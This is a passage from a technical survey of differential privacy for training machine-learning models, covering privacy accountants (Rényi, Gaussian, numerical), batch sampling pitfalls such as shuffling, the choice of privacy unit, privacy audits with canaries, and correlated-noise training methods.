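The right-hand side is a valid δ for every λ, so the accountant computes it for many values of λ and keeps the smallest result. If δ is fixed instead, the accountant finds the smallest ε by minimising $(T K(\lambda)+\ln(1/\delta))/\lambda$ over λ.

K(λ) for one sampled step is at most $q^2\lambda(\lambda+1)/((1-q)\sigma^2)$ plus a small remainder. Ignoring the remainder, the example's total is 0.063λ(λ+1), and the best choice, λ = 13, gives ε ≈ 1.77. Abadi and colleagues instead computed the moments by numerical integration, for λ up to 32, and got 1.26. They reported 9.34 for the same training run under strong composition, about seven times as much.

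Mironov turned this bookkeeping into a definition of privacy. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between two distributions is

$$D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

and an algorithm has Rényi differential privacy of order α with cost $\varepsilon_\alpha$ if this divergence is at most $\varepsilon_\alpha$ for every adjacent pair of datasets. The log moment K(λ) is just λ times the divergence of order λ + 1, so the two methods track the same information. The Rényi version is tidier to use. Costs at the same order simply add, even if the developer changes σ halfway through, and a Gaussian step on the full dataset costs

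$$\varepsilon_\alpha=\frac{\alpha}{2\sigma^2}.$$

At the end of the run, the accountant converts the total to an ordinary guarantee with

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\alpha+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}$$

and keeps the order that gives the smallest ε. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) contains computer-checked proofs of the Gaussian formula and of the conversion.

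Sampled steps are harder to analyze. *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism* (2019) derives a bound of $2q^2\alpha/\sigma^2$ per step if q is at most 1/5, σ is at least 4 and α is not too large. The example only just meets these conditions, and the bound gives ε ≈ 2.5, twice the figure from numerical integration. The bound shows how the privacy loss scales but is too loose for reporting.

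Rényi accounting overestimates ε even when the moments are computed exactly, because a few moments don't determine the tail of a distribution. For a single full-dataset step at σ = 4, the Rényi formula is exact, but the conversion gives ε = 1.23 when the true value is 0.93. The method also fails for algorithms whose privacy loss has no finite moments, such as a variant of DP-SGD mentioned in *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022). However, it never underestimates ε, and its running time doesn't depend on the number of steps.

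### Gaussian differential privacy

Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, took a different route and compared private algorithms with one standard guessing game. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if telling whether it used a given record is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. By their reckoning, μ = 0.5 is reasonably private, μ = 1 is borderline, and μ = 6 promises almost nothing. In terms of membership inference,

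$$\mathrm{TPR}\le\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})+\mu\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The Gaussian mechanism has μ = 1/σ exactly, and steps combine as $\mu=\sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots}$. The conversion to ordinary guarantees is also exact:

$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi(a-b)-e^{\varepsilon}\big[1-\Phi(a+b)\big],\qquad a=\mu/2,\quad b=\varepsilon/\mu .$$

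This is the calculation behind the figures of 0.93 and 418 for steps on the full dataset.

A sampled step doesn't fit any normal curve exactly. But the total loss is a sum of many small terms, and by a central limit theorem that Dong and colleagues prove, a long run of small steps comes close to some μ. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, apply the theorem to Poisson-sampled training, where

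$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)} .$$

In the example, q√T equals 1, so μ is $\sqrt{e^{1/16}-1}\approx0.254$, and the conversion gives ε ≈ 0.94 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A single step on the full dataset at σ = 4 has μ = 0.25, so all 10,000 sampled steps together have almost the same privacy loss as that one step.

The single parameter also gives a much tighter bound for groups. If the guarantee for one record is μ, the guarantee for k records is kμ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker on the example run could identify about 0.23% of single members. For a block of eight records that are all present or all absent, the rate rises to about 15%. Applying group privacy to eight records using only the pair ε = 0.95 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would give a bound of 99.95%. Much of the apparent loss of group privacy therefore comes from using only one point on the privacy curve, though 15% is still a large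 increase.

The central limit theorem gives only an approximation, which may understate the privacy cost. δ depends on the far upper tail of the loss. The loss from a sampled step has a lower limit but no upper limit, so the true tail is heavier than the normal curve suggests, especially when σ is small. Bu and colleagues found the approximation very accurate in their experiments, but Gopi and colleagues found that it could understate ε significantly at q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, while Rényi accounting significantly overstated it. These findings are compatible because the approximation improves with more noise and more steps. A developer can use μ to plan a run but shouldn't present an ε based on it as a proven guarantee.

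### Computing the whole distribution

Modern accountants compute the distribution of the total loss, known as the *privacy loss distribution*, instead of summaries of it. The distribution of a sum of independent terms is the convolution of their distributions. Doing 10,000 convolutions directly would be slow, but the fast Fourier transform (FFT) turns convolution into multiplication. The accountant places the loss distribution of one step on a grid, transforms it, raises each entry to the power T, transforms back and computes δ(ε) from the result. Koskela and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. For a run with q = 0.01, σ = 1.5 and 10,000 steps, they found δ ≈ 0.0496 at ε = 1, and the answer stayed the same to seven decimal places as they refined the grid from 200,000 points to 3.2 million.

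The example run comes out at ε ≈ 0.95, so for this run the central limit approximation was only about 1% too low, while the moments accountant's figure of 1.26 was about a third too high. A developer who accepts ε = 1.26 could therefore train for about 17,000 steps instead of 10,000 at the same noise level.

The remaining difficulty is the error from the grid itself. The early method had only estimates for part of this error. *Tight Differential Privacy for Discrete-Valued Mechanisms and for the Subsampled Gaussian Mechanism* (Koskela, Jälkö and colleagues, 2020) gave strict upper and lower bounds, but they needed a very fine grid for long runs. If rounding shifts the loss of each step by up to h, 10,000 steps could shift the total by 10,000h. Gopi and colleagues shift the rounded distribution so that its mean is exactly right. The rounding errors then behave like random errors with mean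 zero and mostly cancel, leaving a total of several hundred h. Their upper and lower bounds nearly coincide, and for repeated identical steps the computation grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, T. In their speed test, the older implementation became unstable beyond 2,000 steps. Their own software does not accept values of δ below 10⁻¹⁰, because ordinary computer arithmetic is not precise enough at that scale.

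The simplest safe way to put losses on the grid is to round each one up to the next grid point, but this overstates the loss at every step. Doroshenko and colleagues instead take exact points on the curve of δ against $e^{\varepsilon}$ and join them with straight lines. Because the exact curve is convex, the lines never fall below it, so the joined-up curve gives a valid guarantee. It also corresponds to a loss distribution whose values all lie on the grid. They prove that no other safe estimate on the same grid is tighter. They also construct estimates from below, which show how much slack is left, and prove that there is no single best one.

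| Accountant | ε for the example run | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the ε values | about 220 | upper bound |
| Strong composition, exact amplification | about 17 | upper bound |
| Strong composition, as published | 9.34 | uses approximate amplification |
| Moments or Rényi accounting | 1.26 | upper bound |
| Gaussian approximation | 0.94 | can be too low |
| Numerical loss distribution | 0.95 | accurate, with error bounds available |

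Numerical accountants still depend on a correct description of one step, in the form of a worst-case pair of distributions that is at least as easy to tell apart as any pair the algorithm could produce. Each way of forming batches has its own worst-case pair, and some pairs take a lot of computation to handle. For a scheme that assigns each record to randomly chosen steps, *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) cuts the time needed to find the right noise level from several hours to a few minutes. Noise that is correlated across updates needs a different analysis because the steps are no longer independent.

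### How ε responds to noise, sampling and steps

The numerical method gives the most trustworthy answer but no formula, so the approximation for μ remains the easiest way to see what each setting does. When σ is well above 1, $e^{1/\sigma^2}-1$ is close to $1/\sigma^2$, and

$$\mu\approx\frac{q\sqrt T}{\sigma}.$$

Doubling the sampling rate doubles μ, doubling the noise multiplier halves it, and doubling the number of steps raises it by only about 41%. The table starts from the example run and changes one setting at a time, except in the last row. All values are for δ = 10⁻⁵ and use the more precise formula for μ.

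| Change to the run | μ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| σ = 8 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| σ = 2 | 0.53 | 2.1 |
| σ = 1 | 1.31 | 6.0 |
| q = 0.02 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| T = 40,000 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| q = 0.02 and T = 5,000 | 0.36 | 1.4 |

The true values are slightly higher, most noticeably at σ = 1. For 40,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues report an ε of 2.55 with the moments accountant and 24.22 with strong composition. The last row doubles the batch size but keeps the number of passes over the data at 100, and ε still rises by almost half. δ has much less influence. Reducing it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ raises the example's ε only from 0.94 to 1.2.

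The noise in the average gradient, σC/B, affects learning. The batch size B is q times the number of records N, and substituting this into the approximation gives μ ≈ B√T/(Nσ). For a given C, dataset and number of steps, μ depends only on the ratio of σ to B, which also sets the noise in the average, so bigger batches don't improve the trade-off between privacy and noise. Smaller batches can make it worse, because the approximation becomes inaccurate at low σ. If the example run used batches a quarter of the size with σ = 1, the average gradient would be exactly as noisy, but μ would rise from 0.25 to 0.33. More data does improve the trade-off, because doubling the number of records at the same batch size halves both q and μ.

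### When only the final model is released

All these accountants assume that the attacker sees the weights after every update. This is realistic in federated learning, but many developers publish only the final model. The standard ε still holds in that case, because post-processing cannot weaken a privacy guarantee, but researchers disagree about whether it is higher than necessary. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* that it is, and that even the tight numerical methods overestimate the privacy loss because they assume the attacker sees the intermediate weights.

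The total privacy cost can be lower because noise added in later steps helps hide a record's earlier influence. Suppose a record affects only an early update, so that training with and without it gives slightly different weights. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is not too high, later gradient steps never move the two sets of weights further apart, and each step adds fresh noise that helps mask the difference. Feldman and colleagues used this argument in 2018 to prove *privacy amplification by iteration*. In 2021, Chourasia, Ye and Shokri showed that the privacy loss of full-batch training can level off instead of growing with every step if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Altschuler and Talwar proved in 2022 that it also levels off for ordinary convex losses if the algorithm keeps the weights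 within a bounded region.

Neural networks don't have convex losses. Liang and colleagues drop that condition and keep two others: the loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change abruptly, and the algorithm must pull the weights back into a ball of fixed size after every update. The loss then levels off after roughly

$$\frac{(1+\eta L)^2\,n\,b\,D^2}{\eta^2C^2}$$

steps, where η is the learning rate, L the smoothness constant, n the number of records, b the batch size and D the size of the ball. Constant factors aside, take 60,000 records, batches of 600, C = 1, η = 0.1, L = 10 and D = 10. The formula gives more than a trillion steps. The corresponding figure for convex losses, from Altschuler and Talwar's bound, is about six million. A practical run would end long before either limit made any difference. Many networks also fail the smoothness condition, because the widely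 used ReLU unit has a kink at zero.

Without assumptions of this kind, hiding the intermediate models may gain almost nothing. Consider a loss for which the target record's gradient always has length C and points the same way, while every other record's gradient is zero. An attacker can then compute the sum of all the noisy updates from the final weights. In the example run, the record enters about 100 batches, so it shifts that sum by about 100C, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 4C × √10,000 = 400C. This gives μ ≈ 0.25 for an attacker who sees only the final model, compared with 0.254 for one who sees all 10,000 updates, and ε falls only from 0.95 to about 0.93. Because this loss is linear, a guarantee for arbitrary losses has to cover it. Any proof of a much lower ε must exclude it, either by confining the weights or by requiring the loss to curve.

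## When the reported epsilon does not describe the actual run

A privacy accountant computes ε for a run that forms batches, clips gradients and draws noise exactly as the proof assumes. Actual runs often differ because of a bug or a well-known shortcut. These differences do not change the computed ε, which depends only on the settings the developer entered.

### Shuffled batches

The most common shortcut is to train on shuffled batches of equal size but compute epsilon as if the batches were drawn by Poisson subsampling. It dates from the start of private deep learning, when Abadi and colleagues assumed Poisson subsampling in their proof but wrote that in practice batches are made by shuffling. Most developers still shuffle because it avoids fetching records at random from a large dataset, and equal batches suit compilers that need fixed-size arrays.

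Batches of equal size leak information because each holds a fixed number of records. As Chua and Kamath (2024) explain in *Bridging the gap in differentially private model training*, once one record is in a batch, every other record is less likely to be there. An attacker who works out where all the other records went can identify the target record's batch because it is the only one with a place left. Under Poisson subsampling, the positions of the other records reveal nothing about the target's.

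*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to construct a bad case. Suppose C = 1, σ = 0.5, and training makes one pass over the data in 10,000 batches. Every record has a gradient of −1 except the target, whose gradient is +1. The attacker must tell this dataset from one in which a blank record with zero gradient replaces the target. An ordinary batch of B records sums to −B, the target's batch sums to −B + 2, and the blank's batch sums to −B + 1. If the attacker answers "present" whenever some noisy sum exceeds −B + 4, the probability of that answer is about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ with the target and 10⁻⁹ with the blank. The ratio is about 32,000, so ε must be above 10. The other 9,999 batches almost never reach the threshold, so they do nothing to hide the target.

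In the worst case for Poisson subsampling, the other records contribute nothing, and the attacker looks for a batch that the target has raised from 0 to 1. The target's batch again crosses a threshold of 3 with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. But noise alone now pushes at least one of the 10,000 batches over the threshold with probability about 10⁻⁵, so the ratio falls to about 4.

Chua and colleagues calculated that, at δ = 10⁻⁶, ε for these settings is below 1.96 with Poisson subsampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Training on the data in a fixed order gives an ε of about 11.0, so shuffling adds almost no protection here. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 with Poisson subsampling and above 0.26 with shuffling. But at large enough ε, shuffling is more private than Poisson subsampling.

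In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) found similar gaps for training with several passes over the data, even when the code reshuffles before each pass. All these figures for shuffling are lower bounds. The proven upper bounds are often no better than those for data in a fixed order, so a developer who has shuffled may have no useful ε to report.

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the gap by auditing, which means attacking a procedure and using the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on ε. They found a substantial gap in about two-thirds of the 101 combinations of settings they took from two published studies, one on image classifiers and one on language models. These are some of the largest gaps, at δ = 10⁻⁵.

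| Training data | ε assuming Poisson subsampling | Lower bound on ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (images) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (text) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The language models fared worst, probably because their developers had used little noise. But these audits assume an attacker who chooses every gradient in the dataset, which would ruin any real model. Annamalai and colleagues also trained small networks against weaker attackers. With batches of 100, an attacker who controlled the target's gradient and one other gradient in each batch could prove an ε of 3.46, where the Poisson formula gave 1. With batches of 1,000, the same attacker could prove only 0.96. An attacker who controlled only the target's gradient could never prove an ε above the Poisson figure. Shuffling therefore invalidates the stated guarantee,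 but these experiments don't show that it exposes ordinary records to realistic attackers.

Careless shuffling is worse. Some software shuffles only within a small buffer, and some code forms the batches first and then shuffles their order. At a nominal ε of 0.1, audits found that the actual ε was at least 0.29 for the first variant and at least 1.00 for the second. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code, mostly for non-private training, and found the second mistake in 290 files and the correct order in about 10,800.

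### Batches that match their proofs

One remedy is to use Poisson subsampling after all. Chua, Kumar and colleagues made it practical on large datasets with *truncated Poisson subsampling*. The developer sets a maximum batch size, and the code pads smaller batches with dummy records of zero weight and drops records from larger ones. Padding doesn't change the sum of the gradients. Dropping does, because one record's presence can now push another out, and the analysis covers this by adding at most

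$$T\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\Pr[\text{batch exceeds the maximum}]$$

to δ. Take the example run from the previous section, with q = 0.01, 10,000 steps and ε ≈ 0.95, and suppose the dataset has 60,000 records. The expected batch size is 600, and a maximum of 800 adds less than 10⁻¹⁰ to a δ of 10⁻⁵. The price is that a quarter of the places usually hold dummies. Ganesh (2025), in *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling*, gives a less wasteful analysis for one version of the method.

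Chua, Kumar and colleagues trained private models to predict clicks on 46 million advertising records. At the same noise level, models trained with truncated Poisson batches did about as well as those trained with shuffled batches. When the shuffled runs received the extra noise required by the lower bound on their ε, they did worse than the Poisson runs, except at high ε. Poisson subsampling achieved these results even though it leaves about 37% of records unused in a run the length of one pass over the data.

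Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, proposed a sampler that is closer to shuffling than Poisson subsampling is. In each pass, it assigns every record independently to one randomly chosen batch. Each record is used exactly once, as in shuffling, but batch sizes vary, so an attacker who knows where all the other records went cannot find the last one's batch by elimination. The models were about as accurate as with shuffling at the same noise level, and the estimated privacy was similar to or better than with Poisson subsampling.

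*Random allocation* generalises this by using each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. Fixing the number of appearances helps privacy because Poisson subsampling sometimes uses a record far more often than expected. *Leveraging Randomness in Model and Data Partitioning for Privacy Amplification* (2025) compares the two for 10 steps with an average of 4 appearances. In that case, a record has a 1.2% chance of appearing at least 8 times under Poisson subsampling. According to *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, random allocation is slightly more private than Poisson subsampling in nearly all settings with Gaussian noise, based on the most accurate analysis so far.

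Che and Xu (2026) prove in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* that developers who switch to random allocation can only sometimes keep their Poisson accountants. With Poisson subsampling at q = 1/t, there is a 37% chance that training never uses the record, so no output can be less than 37% as likely with the record as without it. With random allocation, training always uses the record, so an output can be much stronger evidence that the record is absent. The Poisson loss distribution therefore isn't a worst case for random allocation, and using it in a numerical accountant can produce an invalid ε. Poisson bounds on Rényi divergence at whole-number orders from 2 upwards remain valid for random allocation, at least for comparing a run that includes the record with one that leaves it out. Otherwise, the developer can raise the assumed sampling rate slightly or use an accountant designed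 for random allocation.

### What counts as one record

The meaning of ε also depends on which datasets count as adjacent. Fixed-size batches don't fit the usual definition, in which one dataset has an extra record, so researchers often use *zero-out adjacency*, which replaces the record with a blank whose gradient is always zero. This needs no more noise than adding or removing a record. A stricter definition replaces the record with a different real one. For the example run, this roughly doubles μ from 0.25 to 0.5 and raises ε from 0.95 to about 2, so two papers could report different values of ε for identical runs.

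The choice of unit can matter far more. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start and released openly. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. To fill these sequences, the developers joined short documents and split long ones. They also sampled sources according to quality, so some documents appeared in the data up to seven times, though the figure for most sources was under three. The guarantee counts each repeat of a sequence as a separate unit.

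Suppose a private letter fills one sequence and enters the data seven times. Group privacy turns ε = 2 into ε = 14, and δ becomes

$$(1+e^{2}+e^{4}+\dots+e^{12})\times1.1\times10^{-10}\approx2\times10^{-5}.$$

The simpler bound from the first section puts δ at about 10⁻⁴. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ rises from 7.4 to 1.2 million, so the false-alarm bound does not limit the attacker even at a false positive rate of one in a million. For 13 sequences, δ exceeds 1 and the stated (ε, δ) pair provides no guarantee. A single document of about 13,000 tokens fills 13 sequences, even without any repetition.

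This conversion is very pessimistic for the seven copies because it assumes the worst privacy curve consistent with one (ε, δ) pair. *VaultGemma* also gives the noise multiplier (0.614), the expected batch size (about 518,000) and the number of steps (100,000). If the 13 trillion tokens of training data fill about 13 billion sequences, a rough calculation from these settings suggests an ε below 2 for seven identical copies at δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is not a proven guarantee, but it suggests that a developer could get a much tighter bound by running the accountant on the whole group. Doing so would not help protect a fact repeated across thousands of web pages. A developer who wants to protect whole documents or people has to make them the privacy unit before training, and accept more noise or less data.

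### Leaks outside the final run

Developers rarely train only once. Suppose one tries 50 combinations of settings, each in a private run like the example, and publishes the model that does best on private validation data. Publishing all 50 models would give a total ε of about 8.8 under the Gaussian approximation. Publishing only the best reveals less, but the ε of 0.95 for one run does not cover it, because a single unusual record might determine which learning rate is chosen. Papernot and Steinke proved in 2021 that the extra privacy loss can be modest if every trial is private, the developer draws the number of trials at random, and only the best model is released. The total is then typically two or three times the ε of one run. If the trials are not private, no privacy accounting method can give a finite ε for the search.

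*VaultGemma* shows how much searching can precede a final run. To predict good settings, its developers trained seven models with different learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level they studied. The accounting they describe is for the final run. If the earlier runs used the same data, the stated ε does not cover what the choice of settings reveals about that data.

The model also uses a tokenizer that its developers built without differential privacy. A tokenizer's vocabulary comes from strings that are common in a collection of text, and if that text includes private records, an odd entry could reveal a string from them. One record is unlikely to have much effect on a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, but nobody has proved a limit on that effect. The same applies to any statistic computed from the private data before training, such as the average used to rescale an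 input.

Computer arithmetic can also break the guarantee. The proof assumes noise that can take any real value, but a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. Adding noise to 0 and adding noise to 1 can then produce slightly different sets of possible outputs, and an output that appears in only one set reveals with certainty which value was used. Mironov demonstrated this attack on a standard noise generator in 2012. Using only noise values that are whole-number multiples of a fixed step avoids the problem if the code also rounds the data to multiples of that step.

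### How a privacy audit works

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit gives a lower limit. If the lower limit exceeds the claimed upper limit, the claim is false. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes the general procedure. The auditor picks a dataset and a *canary*, an artificial record that should be easy to detect. In each trial, a coin toss decides whether the canary goes into the training data. After training, an attack scores the model, for example on how well it predicts the canary, and the auditor guesses "present" if the score passes a threshold. Repeating this many times gives a true positive rate (TPR) and a false positive rate (FPR).

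The two rates are estimates, so the auditor uses the least favourable values in their confidence intervals. Rearranging the false-alarm bound then gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{low}}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}_{\text{high}}}.$$

Suppose an auditor trains 500 models with the canary and 500 without it, and the attack flags 250 of the first group and none of the second. The true FPR could be as high as 0.74%, and the true TPR as low as 45.5%. The auditor can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that ε is at least about 4.1. Even a perfect attack on these 1,000 models would give a lower bound of no more than 4.9. Annamalai and colleagues had the same problem with a small image classifier trained on shuffled data at a nominal ε of 1. They could not refute the claim with 1,000 models but could with 10,000.

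In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) audited published code for backpropagation clipping, a new method with a reported ε of 0.21 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They trained models on the MNIST digits with and without one added example, and could tell the two groups apart well enough to show with 99.9999999% confidence that ε was above 2.79.

*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes what appears to be the same bug. The code divided each gradient by the batch size B before clipping it to norm C, when it should have clipped first. One record could then contribute up to C to the average, but the noise was only large enough to hide a contribution of C/B. With batches of 100, the noise is a hundred times too small. The error doesn't crash the program, and the model may even look better than expected.

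An audit that finds no violation is much weaker evidence than one that finds a violation, because the attack may have been poor. Results depend heavily on what the auditor can see and change. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) audited models with ε = 10 using only the final model. They chose the starting weights to make the canary as visible as possible, which the privacy proof allows. With 1,000 training records, they could prove an ε of at least 7.21 on MNIST and 6.95 on CIFAR-10. On the full datasets, these figures fell to 6.48 and 4.96. The remaining gap below 10 could reflect weak attacks or extra protection from hiding the intermediate weights, and the audit doesn't show which.

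### Audits with few training runs

Training thousands of models is impractical when the models are large. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr et al., 2023) needed only two training runs, because its auditor sees every update and can test each one for the canary's gradient. The paper compared the results with the algorithm's whole privacy curve instead of a single (ε, δ) pair, and came close to the proven ε on ordinary datasets. Its audits also found bugs that earlier audits had missed. Developers can use this method to test their own code, but it isn't available to an outsider who has only the finished model.

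Steinke and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number to one by planting many canaries at once. A separate coin toss decides whether each canary goes in. After training, the auditor guesses "in" for those with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and makes no guess about the rest. If training is private with δ = 0, each guess is right with probability at most

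$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1},$$

which is 73% at ε = 1. A hundred correct guesses out of a hundred would prove, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 3.5.

Steinke and colleagues acknowledge that one-run auditing saves computation but gives looser bounds. Their bounds weaken as the number of ordinary training records grows, and when the auditor sees only the final model, they are very sensitive to the number of canaries. More canaries allow more guesses, but the canaries also affect one another's scores. *UniAud* (2025) likewise reports that one-run audits lose power as the number of audit examples increases. Annamalai and colleagues avoided one-run methods when they tested shuffling because they judged them too loose, even with a powerful attacker.

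Later work has narrowed the gap. Mahloujifar and colleagues put one canary from each of many small sets into the training data and have the auditor guess which one it was. According to *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025), this gives better estimates than the original method. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* tested its own audit on the faulty clipping code and detected the violation at every claimed privacy level, while an earlier method detected it only when the claimed ε was small. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) aims to design canaries that are easy to detect but disturb one another less. A low result from a one-run audit still cannot replace a proof.

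*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) audits a model after its release, without planted canaries, by comparing records that were in the training data with records that were not. The two groups may differ in other ways. If the members are older documents, for example, an attack could succeed by detecting their age. The method has to correct for such differences, as observational medical studies do when they can't assign treatments at random, and its conclusions depend on how well it does so.

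### Reporting a guarantee and proving that it holds

A reader can't interpret ε = 2 without knowing what it protects and how the developer calculated it. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published SP 800-226, a guide to evaluating claims of differential privacy. It treats the unit of privacy as much a part of the guarantee as ε, and warns of hazards such as faulty implementations. Ponomareva and colleagues ask developers of private models to state the unit, the adjacency convention, the accountant and its assumptions about batches, and which uses of the data, including tuning, the guarantee covers. *VaultGemma* reports most of these details, so outsiders can recognise the limits of its ε.

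Gomez and colleagues also propose reporting μ, the single parameter of Gaussian differential privacy, as the headline number whenever a Gaussian curve closely fits the run's actual privacy curve, and publishing the full curve when it doesn't. A developer would compute μ numerically to get a valid bound, rather than use the central limit theorem's approximation. From the example run's μ of about 0.25, a reader can work out how well an attacker could do at every false positive rate, without choosing a δ. *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) goes further and sets the noise directly from a limit on membership inference. Reporting μ works less well for runs with little noise, because rare but large privacy losses can make the Gaussian fit poor. It also doesn't fix the problems caused by a badly chosen unit or a shuffled dataset.

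Readers of even a complete report must trust that the training happened as described. Noise makes a model worse, so a company has a reason to use less of it than it claims. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found a component of Apple's privacy system uploading data with differential privacy switched off. In principle, a company could attach a zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically certifies that a computation followed its stated rules without revealing the data, but this is still far too slow for training. Ge and colleagues report that it can multiply the computation required by more than 1,000 for a model of only 10 million parameters.

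Ge and colleagues' alternative relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can certify to outsiders which program it is running. Training a language model entirely inside one took 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training on GPUs. They therefore let untrusted GPUs compute and clip the gradients, while the protected processor adds the noise, updates the weights and recomputes randomly chosen steps to check them. This increased training time by only 4.4% to 14.9%.

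Random checks can miss cheating that happens on only a few steps. If the processor rechecked 5% of steps, a company that cheated on 50 of them would escape detection about 8% of the time, and one that cheated on 100 would escape about 0.6% of the time. In the attacks that Ge and colleagues tried, forging fewer than 50 steps brought little or no gain in accuracy and no measurable increase in membership leakage, though they don't claim to have tried every attack.

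A certificate of this kind confirms only that the declared algorithm ran, so the algorithm may not have the declared ε. For example, Ge and colleagues' own description of DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the actual batch size. The standard proof does not cover that step with Poisson batches, but the hardware would still certify the run.

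## Other training algorithms built on clipping and noise

Most alternatives to DP-SGD keep its clipping and Gaussian noise but change another part of the training step. Some make the noise in each update depend on the noise in earlier ones, so that part of the noise cancels. Others clip each user's whole contribution as a single vector, or pass the noisy gradient to a different optimiser.

### Noise that cancels later

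With a fixed learning rate η, the weights after t updates equal the starting weights minus η times the sum of the noisy gradients. An error in one gradient therefore does little harm if a later step cancels it. DP-SGD draws independent noise at every step and never deliberately cancels earlier noise, so after T steps the noise in each coordinate of the sum has a standard deviation of σC√T, or 100σC for 10,000 steps.

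*Tree aggregation*, which two groups published in 2010 and 2011 for counting events in a stream, adds noise to sums over blocks of steps instead. The blocks have lengths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and any running sum can be built from a few of them. The first 13 gradients, for example, are a block of eight, a block of four and a block of one, so their sum contains three draws of noise instead of 13. But each gradient now belongs to several blocks, so each block needs more noise to hide it. If training uses every record once in 10,000 steps, a gradient belongs to at most 14 blocks, which raises the noise on each by a factor of √14. No running sum needs more than 13 blocks, so the worst error is √14 × √13 × σC, or about 13.5σC. Both counts grow with the logarithm of T, so the error does too.

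In 2021, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues built a training algorithm, DP-FTRL, on this idea. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", a method that picks the next weights using the sum of all past gradients and a penalty for moving far from the start. When the weights are unconstrained, its updates match those of gradient descent. The main attraction of DP-FTRL is that its privacy guarantee doesn't need randomly sampled batches. That suits training on phones, which are available only when they are charging and on Wi-Fi.

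A simpler pattern shows why cancelling earlier noise requires larger fresh noise. Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, consider an algorithm that draws fresh noise $z_t$ at each step but adds $z_t-\lambda z_{t-1}$ to the gradient, which cancels a fraction λ of the previous draw. With λ = 0.99, only 1% of each old draw stays in the running sum. But an attacker who sees every update can undo the cancellation by keeping a total, multiplying it by 0.99 at each step and adding the new update. Each total then contains a single draw of noise, while the target's gradient appears in successive totals with weights 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on. Together, these are as revealing as a single gradient about 7.1 times as long, so the fresh noise has to be 7.1 times larger. Even with this larger noise, the algorithm reduces the worst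 error over 10,000 steps from 100σC to about 10σC.

Correlated noise makes individual gradients noisier. In a 40-step demonstration with two weights, Pillutla and colleagues compared independent noise with an optimised correlated pattern at the same privacy level. With the correlated pattern, the typical error in a single gradient rose from 1.10 to 1.70, while the error in the running sums fell from 6.02 to 2.34.

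### Matrix factorisation and its memory cost

All these patterns are cases of one construction. Stack the clipped gradients as the rows of a matrix **G**, and let **A** be the matrix with ones on and below the diagonal, so that **AG** contains the running sums. Factor **A** into two lower-triangular matrices, **A** = **BC** (in bold, to distinguish them from the batch size and clipping norm). With independent Gaussian noise **Z**, the algorithm computes

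$$\mathbf B(\mathbf C\mathbf G+\mathbf Z)=\mathbf A\mathbf G+\mathbf B\mathbf Z .$$

Privacy depends only on **CG** + **Z**, because multiplying by **B** is post-processing. If training uses each record once and the clipping norm is 1, the largest standard deviation in any running sum is

$$\sigma\times(\text{length of the longest row of }\mathbf B)\times(\text{length of the longest column of }\mathbf C).$$

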